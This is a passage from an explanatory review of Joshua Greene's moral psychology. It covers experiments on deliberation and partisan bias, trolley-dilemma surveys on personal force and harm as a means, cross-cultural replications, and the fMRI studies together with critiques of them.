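Greene's remedy for conflict between groups, deliberate reasoning, has been tested less directly than his account of what causes it. Jim Everett and colleagues (2017), in *Deliberation Erodes Cooperative Behavior*, compared quick and slow decisions in games with members of one's own group and of a competing group. Participants practised deciding quickly beforehand so that few would miss the deadline. People cooperated less when they decided slowly, even with the competing group, and they favoured their own group by about the same amount at either speed.

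Greene can reply that these players were deliberating about their own winnings. People can use the manual mode to pursue any goal, and he recommends using it for an impartial one. This reply is consistent with his account of reasoning, but it also means that "think slowly" is poor advice for anyone who wants their own side to win.

A finding by Dan Kahan, a professor of law and psychology at Yale, looks worse for Greene. In *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2017), Kahan, Peters and colleagues gave 1,111 American adults a small table of results to interpret. One version showed results from a trial of a skin cream. Of the patients who used the cream, 223 got better and 75 got worse. Of those who didn't, 107 got better and 21 got worse. The cream did harm, since 75 percent of its users improved, compared with 84 percent of the others, but many people conclude that it works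 because 223 is the largest number.

Other participants saw the same figures with different labels. The rows represented cities that had or had not banned carrying concealed handguns in public, and the columns showed whether crime had fallen or risen. Kahan and his colleagues swapped the column headings for half the participants, so some tables supported the ban and others counted against it.

On the skin cream question, people who were good with numbers were more often right, whatever their politics. On the handgun ban question, they were good at finding the correct answer when it suited their side and much worse when it didn't. Among partisans with strong numerical skills, those whose side the data favoured were 45 percentage points more likely to be right than those whose side the data counted against. Among partisans with weak skills, the gap was 25 points. Kahan argues that people who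 can do the calculation do it selectively, stopping at the obvious answer if they like it and checking further if they don't.

This would weaken the case for relying on the manual mode, since the people best equipped to use it were the most divided. But people may also have honest reasons to check a surprising result more carefully, and the design does not distinguish that caution from party loyalty.

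The finding has not held up well. Cristina Ballarini and Steven Sloman (2017), in *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"*, followed the same method and found that people were biased towards their own side, but did not find that the bias grew with numerical skill. More encouragingly, when people had to consider competing interpretations of the table before choosing one, those with strong numerical skills were better than the others at accepting data that contradicted their politics. Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and Rand (2023) found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large probability sample of Americans. Skill at reasoning probably doesn't make partisans more biased in general, but it doesn't remove their bias either.

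One of the rules at the end of Greene's *Moral Tribes* is to focus on the facts and make others do the same. An experiment by Philip Fernbach and colleagues (2013) supported this rule. They asked people to explain, step by step, how a policy they favoured would work. The participants realised that they understood it less well than they had thought, and their views became more moderate. Jarret Crawford and John Ruscio (2021) tried three times to replicate this. As before, explaining the policies made people less sure that they understood them, but it did not make their views more moderate.

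### Wright's objection: bias about facts and interests

Robert Wright, a journalist who has written several books on evolution and human nature, reviewed *Moral Tribes* in *The Atlantic* in 2013. He accepted that evolution had equipped people to take their own side, but he disagreed with Greene about why groups fight. He thought they fight less because they hold different moral values than because each side has a biased view of the facts and of its own interests. Two nations can agree that it is wrong to steal land or attack the innocent and still go to war over who stole and who attacked first.

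If he is right, a shared moral standard would help much less than Greene hopes, because each side would apply it to its own version of events and conclude that it was in the right.

There is plenty of evidence for the bias. In a 1954 study, Albert Hastorf and Hadley Cantril showed students a film of a rough football game between Princeton and Dartmouth. Princeton students counted about twice as many fouls by the Dartmouth team as Dartmouth students did, though both groups presumably thought fouls were wrong.

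Greene describes a similar problem in his book, which he calls biased fairness. Linda Babcock and colleagues (1995) had pairs of people negotiate a settlement after a road accident, one as the injured person and one as the defendant. Both read the same file, and delay cost them money. When people knew their roles before reading, 28 percent of pairs failed to agree. When they learned their roles only afterwards, 6 percent failed. The negotiators came from the same culture, so a difference in moral values cannot explain the extra failures.

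Partisans also misjudge who their opponents are. According to *Partisan animosity through the lens of blame*, Americans in one survey guessed that 32 percent of Democrats were gay, lesbian or bisexual, when the true figure was 6 percent. They guessed that 38 percent of Republicans earned over $250,000 a year, when 2.2 percent did. Douglas Ahler and Gaurav Sood found that correcting such errors reduced hostility, as Wright's view would predict.

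Greene addressed part of this objection in his Carnegie Council talk, though he was not replying to Wright. He said that the self-serving biases of individuals reappear at the level of groups, "pulling for us", and he granted that each side will claim its own policy makes people happiest. But he thinks the question of which policy does so has a true answer, so evidence can settle it over time, even if the two sides move "ten steps forward and nine steps back". He thinks that when they argue about rights, they are only restating their gut reactions.

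This reply works better for some disputes than for others. The question of whether a health policy saves lives has an answer, and Greene and Wright could agree that bias is the main obstacle to finding it. Greene's other examples include abortion and gay marriage, where people who accepted all the same facts might still disagree, and there Greene's diagnosis looks stronger than Wright's. The proposal that happiness should be the common standard is a separate matter and needs an ethical defence as well as a psychological one.

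### Tango: opponents on the same team

Greene told the Harvard Gazette that his book *Moral Tribes* was "very philosophical" and offered little practical guidance, and that this made him reconsider how to spend his time. He and his colleagues went on to develop Tango, an online quiz game that puts a Democrat and a Republican on the same team (*Social media fueled divisions. Teaming up may help heal*, Harvard Gazette, 2025).

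Both players know which party the other supports. They answer each question privately, then discuss it by chat and agree on a joint answer. They earn money for accuracy, according to the Templeton World Charity Foundation, which funded the research. Some questions favour one side's general knowledge. Democrats tend to know the characters in the television series *Stranger Things*, and Republicans tend to know the family in *Duck Dynasty*, so each player has a reason to value the other's help. Later questions are more awkward. Players on the left are more likely to know that immigrants commit relatively few crimes, and players on the right are more likely to know that relatively few gun deaths involve assault-style weapons.

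The team ran five randomized trials with 4,493 players recruited online and published the results in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025. Harvard University (2024) reports that players' warmth towards the other party rose by an average of 9 degrees on a feelings scale, which the researchers equate with undoing about 15 years of growing polarization. Players also became more willing to admit that the other side had valid points. In one trial they could divide $100 as they liked, and those who had played with a political opponent were far more generous to members of the other party. Some effects of one hour of play lasted up to four months.

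That is a large and unusually durable change for such a short exercise, and how people allocate money is a better measure than how warmly they say they feel. Attitudes to democracy improved only briefly, according to Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Can a Game Help Heal Division* (2026). *Political polarization threatens fairness and reciprocity in the USA* cites a large study of a brewery's commercial in which people with opposed views build furniture together. Watching it cut hostility between partisans by about half a standard deviation but barely changed antidemocratic attitudes.

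The Tango team also tried the game in August 2024 with new students at Cornell University's business school, where 188 completed all the measures. After 20 minutes of play, their belief that both liberals and conservatives can make valid points rose by 4.9 on a 100-point scale, and by 7.4 among those whose partner had different views. In the mixed pairs, 73 percent chose to share their names and email addresses with their partners, compared with 60 percent in like-minded pairs. The online trials are the stronger evidence, because the draft report describes no comparison group of students who didn't play, and the players were all new arrivals with good reason to want to meet people.

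Tango gives Wright's view some support. Players become less hostile without first agreeing on a moral standard, and the team describes the aim of its difficult questions as "accepting facts, not reconciling values". But the trials measured players' feelings about their political opponents and their treatment of them. It is less clear whether a Democrat and a Republican who have played together are any better at settling a dispute over abortion or taxes.

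Greene says that dialogue between divided groups is still essential, but that it needs a basic sense of being on the same team. He compares playing Tango to "two chimps picking bugs out of each other's fur" rather than to two clever people debating immigration. In his camera analogy, the game uses the automatic settings on a problem for which he had prescribed the manual mode in *Moral Tribes*. Its designers had to reason about which questions would make opponents useful to each other, but the players only need to want to win.

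## Survey experiments: which details of a trolley case change the answer

Greene distrusts some gut reactions because he thinks they respond to a few cues and miss much else that matters. To check this, researchers have to identify the cues, and asking people directly doesn't work well. In *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications*, Hauser, Cushman and colleagues (2007) collected answers to a series of dilemmas online and found that most people could not give a justification that accounted for their own judgments. Researchers therefore change one detail of a story at a time and compare how many people approve.

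### One story per person

For *Pushing Moral Buttons* (2009), Greene, Cushman and colleagues paid people in public places in New York and Boston three dollars each to judge a single story. In the footbridge story, a man named Joe can push a railway workman who is wearing a heavy backpack. Participants said whether the push was morally acceptable and then rated it on a nine-point scale. Other participants read the same story with a detail changed.

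Each person judged only one version, so nobody could adjust a second answer to make it consistent with the first. But this meant the researchers could compare only groups. They could say that fewer people approved of one version than of another, but not that any particular person would have changed her mind.

Some participants didn't believe the story. Somebody who doubts that a body can stop a trolley may reject the push because it would kill a sixth person without saving the five. Greene and his colleagues asked participants to suspend disbelief and excluded 31 who said they could not. They asked the rest to estimate how likely it was that Joe's plan would really turn out as described, better, or worse. People who expected a worse result rated the action as less acceptable, but the differences between versions remained after the researchers controlled for these estimates.

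### Pushing, touching and distance

In the standard footbridge case, 31 percent approved of the push. In what Greene calls the remote footbridge case, Joe stands away from the bridge and throws a switch that opens a trapdoor under the workman. According to *Moral Tribes* (pp. 214–216), 63 percent approved of this, although the workman still dies and his body still stops the trolley.

In the trapdoor version, Joe is no longer close to the workman, no longer touches him and no longer pushes him. Two further versions separate these changes. When the researchers put the trapdoor switch on the footbridge, next to the workman, 59 percent approved, which is not statistically different from the 63 percent who approved when the switch was farther away. Distance therefore seems to matter little. When Joe used a long pole to push the workman off, approval fell to 33 percent, about the same as for pushing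 him by hand. Touching also seems to matter little, so the push itself probably explains the lower approval.

In Greene's account, a person uses personal force when their own muscles produce the force that acts on the victim, either directly through the hands or through a rigid object such as a pole. Shooting someone doesn't count, because an explosion drives the bullet, and neither does dropping a weight on someone by pulling a lever, because gravity supplies the force.

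The average ratings differed less sharply than the percentages. On the nine-point scale, pushing by hand scored 3.89 and pushing with the pole 4.15, while the two trapdoor versions scored 5.14 and 5.02. A shift of about one point doubled the share of people who said yes, presumably because many people were close to the line between yes and no.

The researchers repeated the test online with 91 volunteers and a story about a speedboat. The driver can reach five drowning swimmers in time only by getting rid of a passenger who cannot swim. Volunteers rated the driver's action on a seven-point scale from "forbidden" to "obligatory", with "permissible" at 4. The average rating was 2.28 for pushing the passenger out by hand, 2.33 for pushing him out with an oar, and 3.3 for accelerating so that he tumbled off the back. As in the earlier test, pushing made the action seem worse, but even accelerating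 was rated below "permissible" on average.

### Harm as a means and harm as a side effect

The switch and footbridge cases also differ in a way that Thomson considered. The workman on the footbridge dies as a means to the rescue, while the person on the side track dies as a side effect. Greene's test is to imagine that the victim magically disappears. The footbridge plan would then fail, but the switch plan would still work and nobody would die.

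The doctrine of double effect, which Foot examined in 1967, distinguishes harm used as a means from harm caused as a side effect. To test whether ordinary judgments follow it, Greene's team used a story that combined personal force with harm as a side effect. In the obstacle collide case, Joe is on a narrow footbridge over the side track, and the switch that can save the five is at the far end. A workman is in the way, and Joe can reach the switch in time only by running into him and knocking him off the bridge to his death. Joe uses personal force, but he doesn't use the workman to save the five. Among people who read this version, 81 percent approved, which is statistically indistinguishable from the 87 percent who approved of throwing the switch in the original case.

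In the cases so far, people seem to follow the doctrine of double effect, but Thomson's loop case does not fit this pattern. In that case the rescuer needs the one man's body to stop the trolley, yet 81 percent of participants approved of turning the trolley.

Greene wanted another case because the loop is an unusual track layout. In the collision alarm case, one trolley is heading for five people and a second is running harmlessly on another line. Joe can turn the second trolley onto a side track, where it will hit a man standing next to a sensor. The sensor will detect the collision and cut power to the whole system, which will stop the first trolley. The man's death is as much a means here as in the footbridge case, but 86 percent approved of turning the trolley.

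| Case | How the one person dies | Personal force | Role of the death | Approve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | Trolley turns onto a side track | No | Side effect | 87% |
| Collision alarm | Second trolley hits him and sets off an alarm | No | Means | 86% |
| Loop | Trolley turns onto a track that loops back | No | Means | 81% |
| Obstacle collide | Joe knocks him off while running to the switch | Yes | Side effect | 81% |
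| Remote footbridge | Trapdoor, switch far away | No | Means | 63% |
| Footbridge switch | Trapdoor, switch beside him | No | Means | 59% |
| Footbridge pole | Joe pushes him with a pole | Yes | Means | 33% |
| Footbridge | Joe pushes him by hand | Yes | Means | 31% |

Most people disapprove only when Joe both uses personal force and needs the victim as a means. In *Moral Tribes*, Greene calls this a "magic combination" and compares it to two medicines that do more together than the sum of their separate effects. Statisticians call such an effect an interaction.

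Greene and colleagues tested the interaction between personal force and intention with 366 people and four stories. One was the loop case, and another added a heavy weight behind the man on the loop that stops the trolley, so his death is a side effect. The other two took place on the narrow footbridge, where Joe either knocks the workman off by running into him or deliberately pushes him out of the way. The deliberate push had an average acceptability rating of 4.98, while the other three stories averaged between 5.85 and 6.25.

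The deliberate push is a slightly awkward example of harm as a means, because Joe has to get past the workman but doesn't need him to die. The researchers acknowledge this and point out that someone could say the same of the original footbridge case, where Joe needs a heavy object on the track and would be glad if the man survived. How much of an event a person intends is an old problem for the doctrine of double effect, and researchers who run a survey have to settle it by how they sort their stories.

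They also reanalysed 19 stories from an earlier web survey by Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006), in *The role of conscious reasoning and intuition in moral judgment*. The stories in this survey varied much more, and most of the respondents came from the United States, Canada or the United Kingdom. The average ratings on the seven-point scale were:

| | Harm as a means | Harm as a side effect |
|---|---|---|
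| With personal force | 2.92 | 4.53 |
| Without personal force | 3.58 | 4.25 |

Personal force lowered the rating by 0.66 when the death was a means, and made no reliable difference when it was a side effect. Whether the death was a means or a side effect changed the rating by 1.61 with personal force and by 0.67 without it. The two features therefore matter mainly in combination. Using someone as a means also seems to count against an action by itself, but less strongly.

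In *Moral judgment reloaded*, Christensen, Flexas and colleagues (2014) found a similar sensitivity in 46 dilemmas that they had revised to make the wording more uniform. Judgments varied with personal force and intention, but also with whether the victim would have died anyway and who benefited, and the effects of these features interacted.

The trapdoor, loop and collision alarm cases all involve harm as a means without personal force, yet in Greene's own figures about 60 percent of people approved of opening the trapdoor and more than 80 percent approved in each of the other two cases. In *Solving the Trolley Problem* (2016), Greene admits that his two factors cannot account for this difference. He calls the theory an approximation, though he knew of none that fitted the data better. In the 2009 paper, he and his colleagues suggested that dropping someone onto a track may be a harm in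 itself, apart from the collision.

The number of lives at stake also changes the answer. In another version the trolley is about to hit a box of explosives on a dam, and the flood will kill millions unless someone pushes the man. Here 70 percent approved of the push, far more than the 31 percent who approved of it to save five, but fewer than the 87 percent who would throw a switch to save five. Greene concludes that the emotional alarm is just as strong and more people override it. The percentages would be the same if the alarm weakened as the stakes rose, so he also relies on how the push feels and on evidence that reflective people approve of it more often.

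### The modular myopia hypothesis

In *Moral Tribes* (pp. 224–240), Greene proposes the modular myopia hypothesis to explain why people judge the footbridge case differently from the loop case, even though the victim's body stops the trolley in both. He calls it the most complicated single idea in the book. It combines the dual-process theory with John Mikhail's account of how people represent actions. Mikhail, a legal scholar and philosopher, built on work by the philosophers Alvin Goldman and Michael Bratman.

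On Mikhail's account, people represent an action as a chain of events that starts with a movement of the body and ends with the agent's goal. In the switch case, the hands move, the switch moves, the rails line up, the trolley turns and the five are safe. Each event on this main chain has to happen for the plan to work. The death of the person on the side track lies on a branch that splits off where the trolley turns, because the five would be just as safe if the side track were empty.

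In the footbridge case, the rescuer pushes the man onto the track, the trolley hits him and stops, and the five are safe. Here the collision is a link in the main chain. The plan also has branches, such as the grief of the man's family, but the rescue doesn't depend on them.

Greene then proposes that the brain has an alarm that checks a person's own plans for violence. He thinks it evolved because planning made our ancestors dangerous. An animal that can think ahead can use violence as a general tool, and almost any adult human can kill any other by, for example, waiting until they are asleep. Surviving victims take revenge, as do the relatives of the dead. People who were strongly reluctant to attack members of their own group would have avoided much of this trouble, and their groups may have cooperated better.

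"Myopia" refers to the claim that the alarm checks only the main chain of a plan. Greene compares this to remembering a song. Most people cannot immediately recall the third line of "I've Been Working on the Railroad" and have to start at the beginning, with each line bringing back the next. He suggests that the alarm works through a plan in the same way, from the movement of the hands to the goal, without following any branches.

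Greene gives two reasons why the alarm would not check side effects. Any action has a huge number of foreseeable side effects, down to the movement of the air beside the track, and checking them all would make the alarm too slow to be useful. Following a branch also requires keeping track of where to return on the main chain, which is easy for a computer but hard for a simple automatic process. The manual mode can do this and takes account of side effects, but it attaches no extra weight to harm as a means, so it favours saving five in every version.

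In Greene's account, the emotional alarm responds to harm on the main chain, the sequence of events by which an action achieves its goal. In the footbridge case, crushing the man stops the trolley, so the alarm goes off and most people reject the push. In the switch case, the death is a side effect, so the alarm does not go off and people can reason in manual mode without an emotional response against turning the trolley.

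In the loop case, the trolley threatens the five in two ways. It can hit them by going straight on, or it can go round the loop and hit them from the other side. Turning the trolley removes the first danger, as in the switch case, and the man's body removes the second. Greene puts the collision with the man on a secondary causal chain, where it has the structure of a side effect and does not set off the alarm, even though the rescuer needs it as a means of saving the five, just as the pusher does.

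A critic may reply that the loop has a single path from the switch to the rescue, and that Greene has drawn the diagram to suit his theory. *Joshua Greene's Modular Myopia Hypothesis* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2014), a blog post on the book, quotes his answer. Turning the trolley away from the five makes sense on its own, but blocking the loop makes sense only once somebody has turned the trolley. This is a reasonable way to decide which chain comes first. But Greene devised this test for the loop, and he needs other cases where it predicts an answer in advance.

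The collision alarm case is harder for the hypothesis to explain. The second trolley has to hit the man, the sensor has to detect the collision and the power has to fail before the five are safe. The man's death is a link in the only causal chain, yet 86 percent still approved. Greene has to add that the emotional alarm reacts weakly unless the chain also includes personal force. He suggests that people may represent a chain of causes partly in terms of forces, so that a harm feels more like their own doing when their muscles produce it. That would explain the high approval in the collision alarm case, but then approval should be as high in the trapdoor cases, and it is lower.

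The best direct evidence for an alarm comes from an experiment by Fiery Cushman, Wendy Mendes and colleagues, which Greene describes in the book. They had people act out violence they knew was harmless, such as hitting a realistic fake leg with a hammer or smashing a doll's head on a table. The participants' blood vessels constricted, a sign of stress. This did not happen when they watched someone else do the same things or made similar movements that didn't look violent. People therefore seem to have an automatic aversion to carrying out violent-looking acts themselves. The experiment did not compare means with side effects, so it did not test the alarm's myopia. The blogger at Philosophical Disquisitions also wonders whether Greene picked results after the fact to suit his evolutionary story.

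Greene has since changed his mind about one part of the hypothesis. In *The rat-a-gorical imperative* (2017), he calls the word "module" a bit misleading, but he still thinks that whatever attaches bad feelings to violent acts doesn't respond to side effects.

### Mikhail's universal moral grammar

Mikhail uses the same diagrams in a theory that has no alarm and is modeled on the linguist Noam Chomsky's work on grammar. Native speakers can tell at once whether a sentence they have never heard before is grammatical, usually without being able to state the rule. Chomsky explained this by an inborn capacity for language. *Reviving Rawls's Linguistic Analogy* (Hauser, Young and Cushman, 2008) similarly proposes that all humans have a moral faculty that produces judgments from the causes and consequences of actions. The title refers to the political philosopher John Rawls, who made the comparison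 with grammar in 1971.

In Mikhail's version, the mind unconsciously analyzes the structure of an action and applies law-like rules to it, including prohibitions on battery and homicide. These rules forbid pushing the man because that uses him as a means, but they permit turning the trolley because the death is a side effect. A single system produces both verdicts without needing emotion or conflict with a second system.

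Greene at first thought Mikhail's theory could not be right, because his own evidence pointed to two competing processes and because most people approve of using the man on the loop. He later combined the two theories by using Mikhail's diagrams to describe what sets off the emotional response.

Surveys provide some evidence on which theory is better. If using someone as a means makes an action wrong, people should object more to the loop case, where the man's body stops the trolley, than to the version where a heavy weight behind him stops it. Mikhail, and later Hauser's team, had found this difference. But Greene and colleagues noticed that the earlier loop story called the victim himself a "heavy object", while the comparison story said that a man was standing in front of one. When they removed this difference in wording, people rated the two cases almost the same. Michael Waldmann and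 Jörn Dieterich had already found the same result.

Personal force is also a problem for the moral grammar theory. Joe uses the workman as a means of stopping the trolley whether he pushes him with a pole or drops him through a trapdoor, but approval is 26 percentage points lower for the pole. It would be strange for a legal code to treat pushing someone with a pole as much worse than opening a trapdoor under him.

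Another result fits Mikhail's theory better. Jiang and Harvey (2025), in *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas*, note that a moral grammar that forbids battery as well as homicide should give the same verdict whether the victim dies or is only injured. They gave English and Chinese participants switch and footbridge stories in which the trolley would either kill people or injure them without lasting harm. How severe the harm was made no detectable difference in either group. Greene's theory makes no clear prediction here, though one might expect a worse harm to set off a stronger alarm.

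### Which effects hold across cultures

If the pattern comes from a basic feature of the human mind, it should appear everywhere. Hauser's team reported that judgments fitted the doctrine of double effect and varied little with gender, age or education, but they noted that their sample covered a limited range of people.

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues analysed 70,000 responses to the switch, loop and footbridge cases in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (2020). The responses came from Moral Machine, a website the team had built to study the ethics of self-driving cars. In all 42 countries, support for the sacrifice was highest in the switch case, lower in the loop case and lowest in the footbridge case. The averages across countries were 81 percent for the switch, 72 percent for the loop and 51 percent for the footbridge.

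The participants were far from typical of their countries. Of the roughly 20,000 who answered optional questions about themselves, 75 percent were men, 75 percent were under 32 and 73 percent had been to college. This may be one reason why 51 percent favoured the push, compared with 31 percent in Greene's survey. Another may be that Awad and his colleagues asked what the man in the story should do, not whether the action was acceptable.

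The nine-point gap between the switch and the loop was small but appeared in every country. It is hard to reconcile with modular myopia, which implies that the alarm is silent in both cases. Greene's own figures, 87 and 81 percent, differ in the same direction, and his groups may have been too small to establish a difference of that size. He could reply that some people notice in manual mode that they are using the man and object to it on principle, but then manual mode does more than count lives.

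Support for the sacrifice varied a good deal between countries. Earlier research had often compared the United States with China or Japan and found Americans more willing to sacrifice one person. Awad and colleagues found this too, but the United States is among the Western countries most in favour, and China and Japan are among the Eastern countries least in favour, so comparing them exaggerates the difference between East and West. Jiang and Harvey's Chinese participants were less willing than the English ones to throw the switch, and both groups were less willing to push a person than to throw the switch.

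Awad's team found that support was higher in countries where people can easily make new friends and leave old ones, which they call relational mobility. Across the 23 countries with a measure of it, the correlation was between 0.56 and 0.67, depending on the case, and it remained after they allowed for wealth, religiosity and individualism. They propose that people who approve of such sacrifices seem less trustworthy to others, and that a bad reputation does more harm where friends are hard to replace. This is plausible, but a correlation between countries cannot establish it.

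These surveys used three fixed stories and could not separate personal force from harm as a means. *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma* (Bago and colleagues, 2022) separated the two by repeating Greene's 2009 experiments in 45 countries, grouped into Western, Eastern and Southern clusters. Personal force made the sacrifice less acceptable in all three clusters. The interaction between personal force and intention appeared clearly in the West. In the East and South the evidence was inconclusive, because the result depended on which participants the researchers excluded. Bago and colleagues found no strong link between people's judgments and how individualist or collectivist they were.

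The effect of pushing is therefore better established than the "magic combination", which nobody has yet convincingly shown to hold outside the West. The combination was the more interesting claim because modular myopia is supposed to explain it.

Young children's answers could help to show whether the principles are inborn. In *Early ethics*, Jean-Tron, Garduño-Espinosa and colleagues (2026) questioned 75 children aged three to six and their mothers at a hospital in Mexico City. They replaced the trolley with a ball that would hurt the children in its path. Among the mothers, 83 percent would divert the ball, 60 percent would drop a child through a hatch into its path, and 23 percent would push the child. These figures are close to Greene's 87, 63 and 31 percent, although nobody in the stories dies.

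The children's figures were 65, 55 and 45 percent. These fell in the same order, but the differences were too small for the researchers to conclude that the children were following either principle. This result doesn't refute Mikhail, because an inborn capacity can take years to develop, as language does. It also fits the idea that children gradually learn to dislike violence. Some of the children may have found the stories confusing, though the researchers included control questions to check for this.

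### What approval rates leave open

A survey like this is a good way to find out which features of a story matter. Without assuming anything about what goes on in people's heads, Greene's team ruled out distance and physical contact as the main reason for rejecting the push and showed that the doctrine of double effect doesn't fully describe what people accept.

Inferring a mental process from approval rates is much harder. *Effects of Instrumentality and Personal Force on Deontological and Utilitarian Inclinations* illustrates the problem with a driver who can swerve and kill an old woman, either by hitting her directly or by hitting a scaffold that collapses on her. People should find the swerve more acceptable in the scaffold version. That could be because they feel less resistance to causing the harm, are more inclined to weigh the lives at stake, or both.

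Suppose a person approves whenever the pull towards saving more lives is stronger than the resistance to harming. With a pull of 5 and a resistance of 3, she approves. She rejects the action if the resistance rises to 6, or if the resistance stays at 3 and the pull falls to 2. In Greene's theory, pushing raises the resistance, but she would also answer "no" if pushing lowered the pull instead.

Agreement between cultures doesn't show whether the resistance is inborn or learned, either. Mikhail and Hauser took the similarity of judgments, together with people's inability to explain them, as a sign of something inborn. Greene once leaned towards an inborn response to personal harm but now thinks learning plays the dominant role. Shoving people hurts them in every country, so children everywhere could learn to avoid it without anyone teaching them a principle.

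Researchers also can't tell from the answers whether emotion produced them. A participant who felt horror at the thought of pushing and one who unconsciously applied a rule against using people would both tick "no".

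## Brain scans of people judging dilemmas

The dual-process theory is about what happens before a person answers a dilemma. A survey records the answer, so Greene and Cohen used a brain scanner to study the earlier stage. If the thought of pushing a man sets off an emotional response and the thought of throwing a switch does not, brain areas linked to emotion should be more active when people consider the push.

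### The 2001 study

The signal from a scanner is too noisy to support conclusions about a single story, so Greene et al. (2001), in *An fMRI Investigation of Emotional Engagement in Moral Judgment*, needed many stories like the switch case and many like the footbridge case. They had to guess what made a story resemble the footbridge case. They called a dilemma "personal" if the action was likely to cause serious bodily harm to a particular person or group, and the harm did not come from deflecting an existing threat onto somebody else. All other moral dilemmas were "impersonal".

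The personal dilemmas included the footbridge case, taking one person's organs to save five, and throwing people off a sinking lifeboat. The impersonal ones included a trolley case with the participant at the wheel, keeping the money from a lost wallet, and voting for a policy that would probably cause more deaths than the alternatives. About a third of the 60 stories posed choices with no moral content, such as whether to take a bus or a train.

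Greene and his colleagues ran two experiments with nine undergraduates in each. Inside the scanner, the students read each story at their own pace and pressed a button for "appropriate" or "inappropriate", with a limit of 46 seconds. The researchers analysed images from the seconds just before and after each answer. The table shows how the personal dilemmas differed from the other two kinds of story.

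| Region | Activity in personal dilemmas | What researchers then linked it to | Same result in second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medial frontal gyrus | Higher | Emotion | Yes |
| Posterior cingulate gyrus | Higher | Emotion | Yes |
| Angular gyrus (both sides) | Higher | Emotion | Yes |
| Middle frontal gyrus (right), part of the DLPFC | Lower | Working memory | No |
| Parietal lobe (both sides) | Lower | Working memory | Yes |

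The prediction about emotion held in both experiments, though they included only 18 people in all. The evidence that people reason more about impersonal dilemmas was weaker. The working-memory areas were less active during personal dilemmas, but they were no more active during impersonal moral dilemmas than when people chose between a bus and a train. In the second experiment, the DLPFC, which later became the theory's main region for reasoning, was not even less active during personal dilemmas.

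The researchers also checked whether the emotional areas were just reacting to unpleasant words. Five participants named the colours of emotional and neutral words, taken partly from the stories, and the areas that had been more active for personal dilemmas showed no difference. This rules out that explanation, but it also leaves some doubt about whether these are emotional areas, since emotional words did not activate them. A technical problem with the scanner prevented the researchers from imaging the orbitofrontal cortex, which overlaps with the VMPFC. Greene had got the idea for the theory from the effects of damage to the VMPFC.

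### Reaction times that came from a few stories

Greene and his colleagues also predicted an effect like the one in the Stroop task. People who approve of a personal harm should take longer to answer than people who reject it, because they have to answer against an emotional response. In the second experiment, approvals of personal harm took 6.8 seconds on average and rejections took 5.0. The other stories showed no significant difference between approvals and rejections. The researchers took this as strong evidence that the emotional response influences the judgment and doesn't merely accompany it.

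McGuire, Langdon and colleagues (2009) reanalyzed the data in *A reanalysis of the personal/impersonal distinction in moral psychology research* and traced the gap to a few stories. The philosopher Selim Berker describes two stories of this kind in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience* (2009). In one, a young architect could push his hated boss off a building and get away with it. In the other, a husband could arrange an attack on his wife so that she will need his comfort. Almost everyone rejected these plans very quickly, which can be explained without a theory of moral conflict.

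Suppose ten people judge two stories. On a difficult story, five approve and five reject, and each of them takes seven seconds. On an easy story, all ten reject the action in four seconds. The average approval then takes seven seconds, while the average rejection takes five, because there are five slow rejections and ten fast ones. Approvals are two seconds slower on average, even though people who approved an action took no longer than people who rejected the same action. Berker proposes calculating the difference within each story first, then averaging those differences.

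Greene accepted the finding in *Dual-Process Morality and the Personal/Impersonal Distinction* (2009) and called the reanalysis "an excellent piece of scientific detective-work". Liane Young, his later co-author, had already pointed out the problem to him. In dilemmas that set the greater good against a real objection, people took no longer to approve the action than to reject it.

The 2001 paper had tried to rule out a related explanation, that people are slow when they disagree with the majority. The researchers added stories in which most people approve of a personal harm. In the best known, enemy soldiers will find and kill a group of people in hiding unless someone smothers a crying baby. People took longer to approve of smothering the baby than to reject the push from the footbridge. But this test has the same weakness as the original result, because it compares answers to different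 stories.

If the theory is right, utilitarian answers to personal dilemmas should still be slower, so Greene needed to explain why they weren't. He pointed to a later experiment in which people who often gave utilitarian answers gave them faster than other answers, while people who rarely gave them were slower when they did. He suggested that an additional process speeds up the habitual utilitarians. People may instead be slow whenever they give an answer that is unusual for them, which would not require a conflict between emotion and reasoning.

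### What was wrong with "personal"

McGuire and colleagues argued that both the dual-process theory and the distinction between personal and impersonal dilemmas had lost their support. Greene replied that these are separate ideas, and that the theory could be right even if he had guessed wrongly which feature of the footbridge case triggers the emotional response. He granted that the distinction could also hold without the theory, since a single system could, in principle, weigh his three criteria against a utilitarian principle and reach the same verdicts.

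*In defense of the personal/impersonal distinction in moral psychology research*, by Moore, Lee and colleagues, applied a similar reanalysis to data from a different experiment and argued that the distinction was real.

But Greene's three criteria do not sort the cases well. Berker takes an example from the philosopher Frances Kamm, in which five people sit on a giant turntable in the path of a trolley. A bystander can push the turntable to swing them out of the way, but the turntable will hit and kill somebody standing next to it. Kamm thinks the push is permissible, yet the harm is personal by Greene's definition because the push creates a new threat. Opening a trapdoor under a man from a distance also counts as personal, although most people would hardly call it up close. Greene later said the criteria were "clearly wrong" and replaced them with personal force.

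Guy Kahane and Nicholas Shackel asked five moral philosophers to go through the dilemmas from the 2001 study. According to Berker, most of the five saw a choice between a deontological and a consequentialist option in only 15 of the 41 moral dilemmas. This matters for the scans as well as the reaction times, because the contrast between personal and impersonal dilemmas came partly from stories like the architect's, where people recoil from a selfish murder. The 2001 scans therefore can't show that the same response drives people's objection to sacrificing one person for five.

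Impersonal dilemmas also affect people's emotions. *How Large Is the Role of Emotion in Judgments of Moral Dilemmas?* (2016) measured people's moods before and after they judged dilemmas. In one experiment with 616 participants, both personal and impersonal dilemmas left people feeling more guilty and hostile and less cheerful. Greene can answer that a mood at the end of a session is different from a quick feeling of alarm at the thought of one action. But the result still weakens the idea that people consider impersonal dilemmas coolly.

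### Hard dilemmas and the DLPFC

For a larger study, *The neural bases of cognitive conflict and control in moral judgment* (2004), Greene, Cohen and three colleagues scanned 32 more people and combined the results with those of the nine students from the second 2001 experiment. They found the amygdala more active during personal dilemmas, a difference the first study had not detected.

This time they also compared the personal dilemmas with one another, treating a dilemma as difficult if the person took a long time to answer it. The crying baby is a typical difficult case. The DLPFC and the anterior cingulate cortex (ACC), a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, were more active when people judged difficult personal dilemmas than when they judged easy ones. Greene and his colleagues thought that the ACC detects when two processes favour different answers, and that the DLPFC then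 overrides the emotional response.

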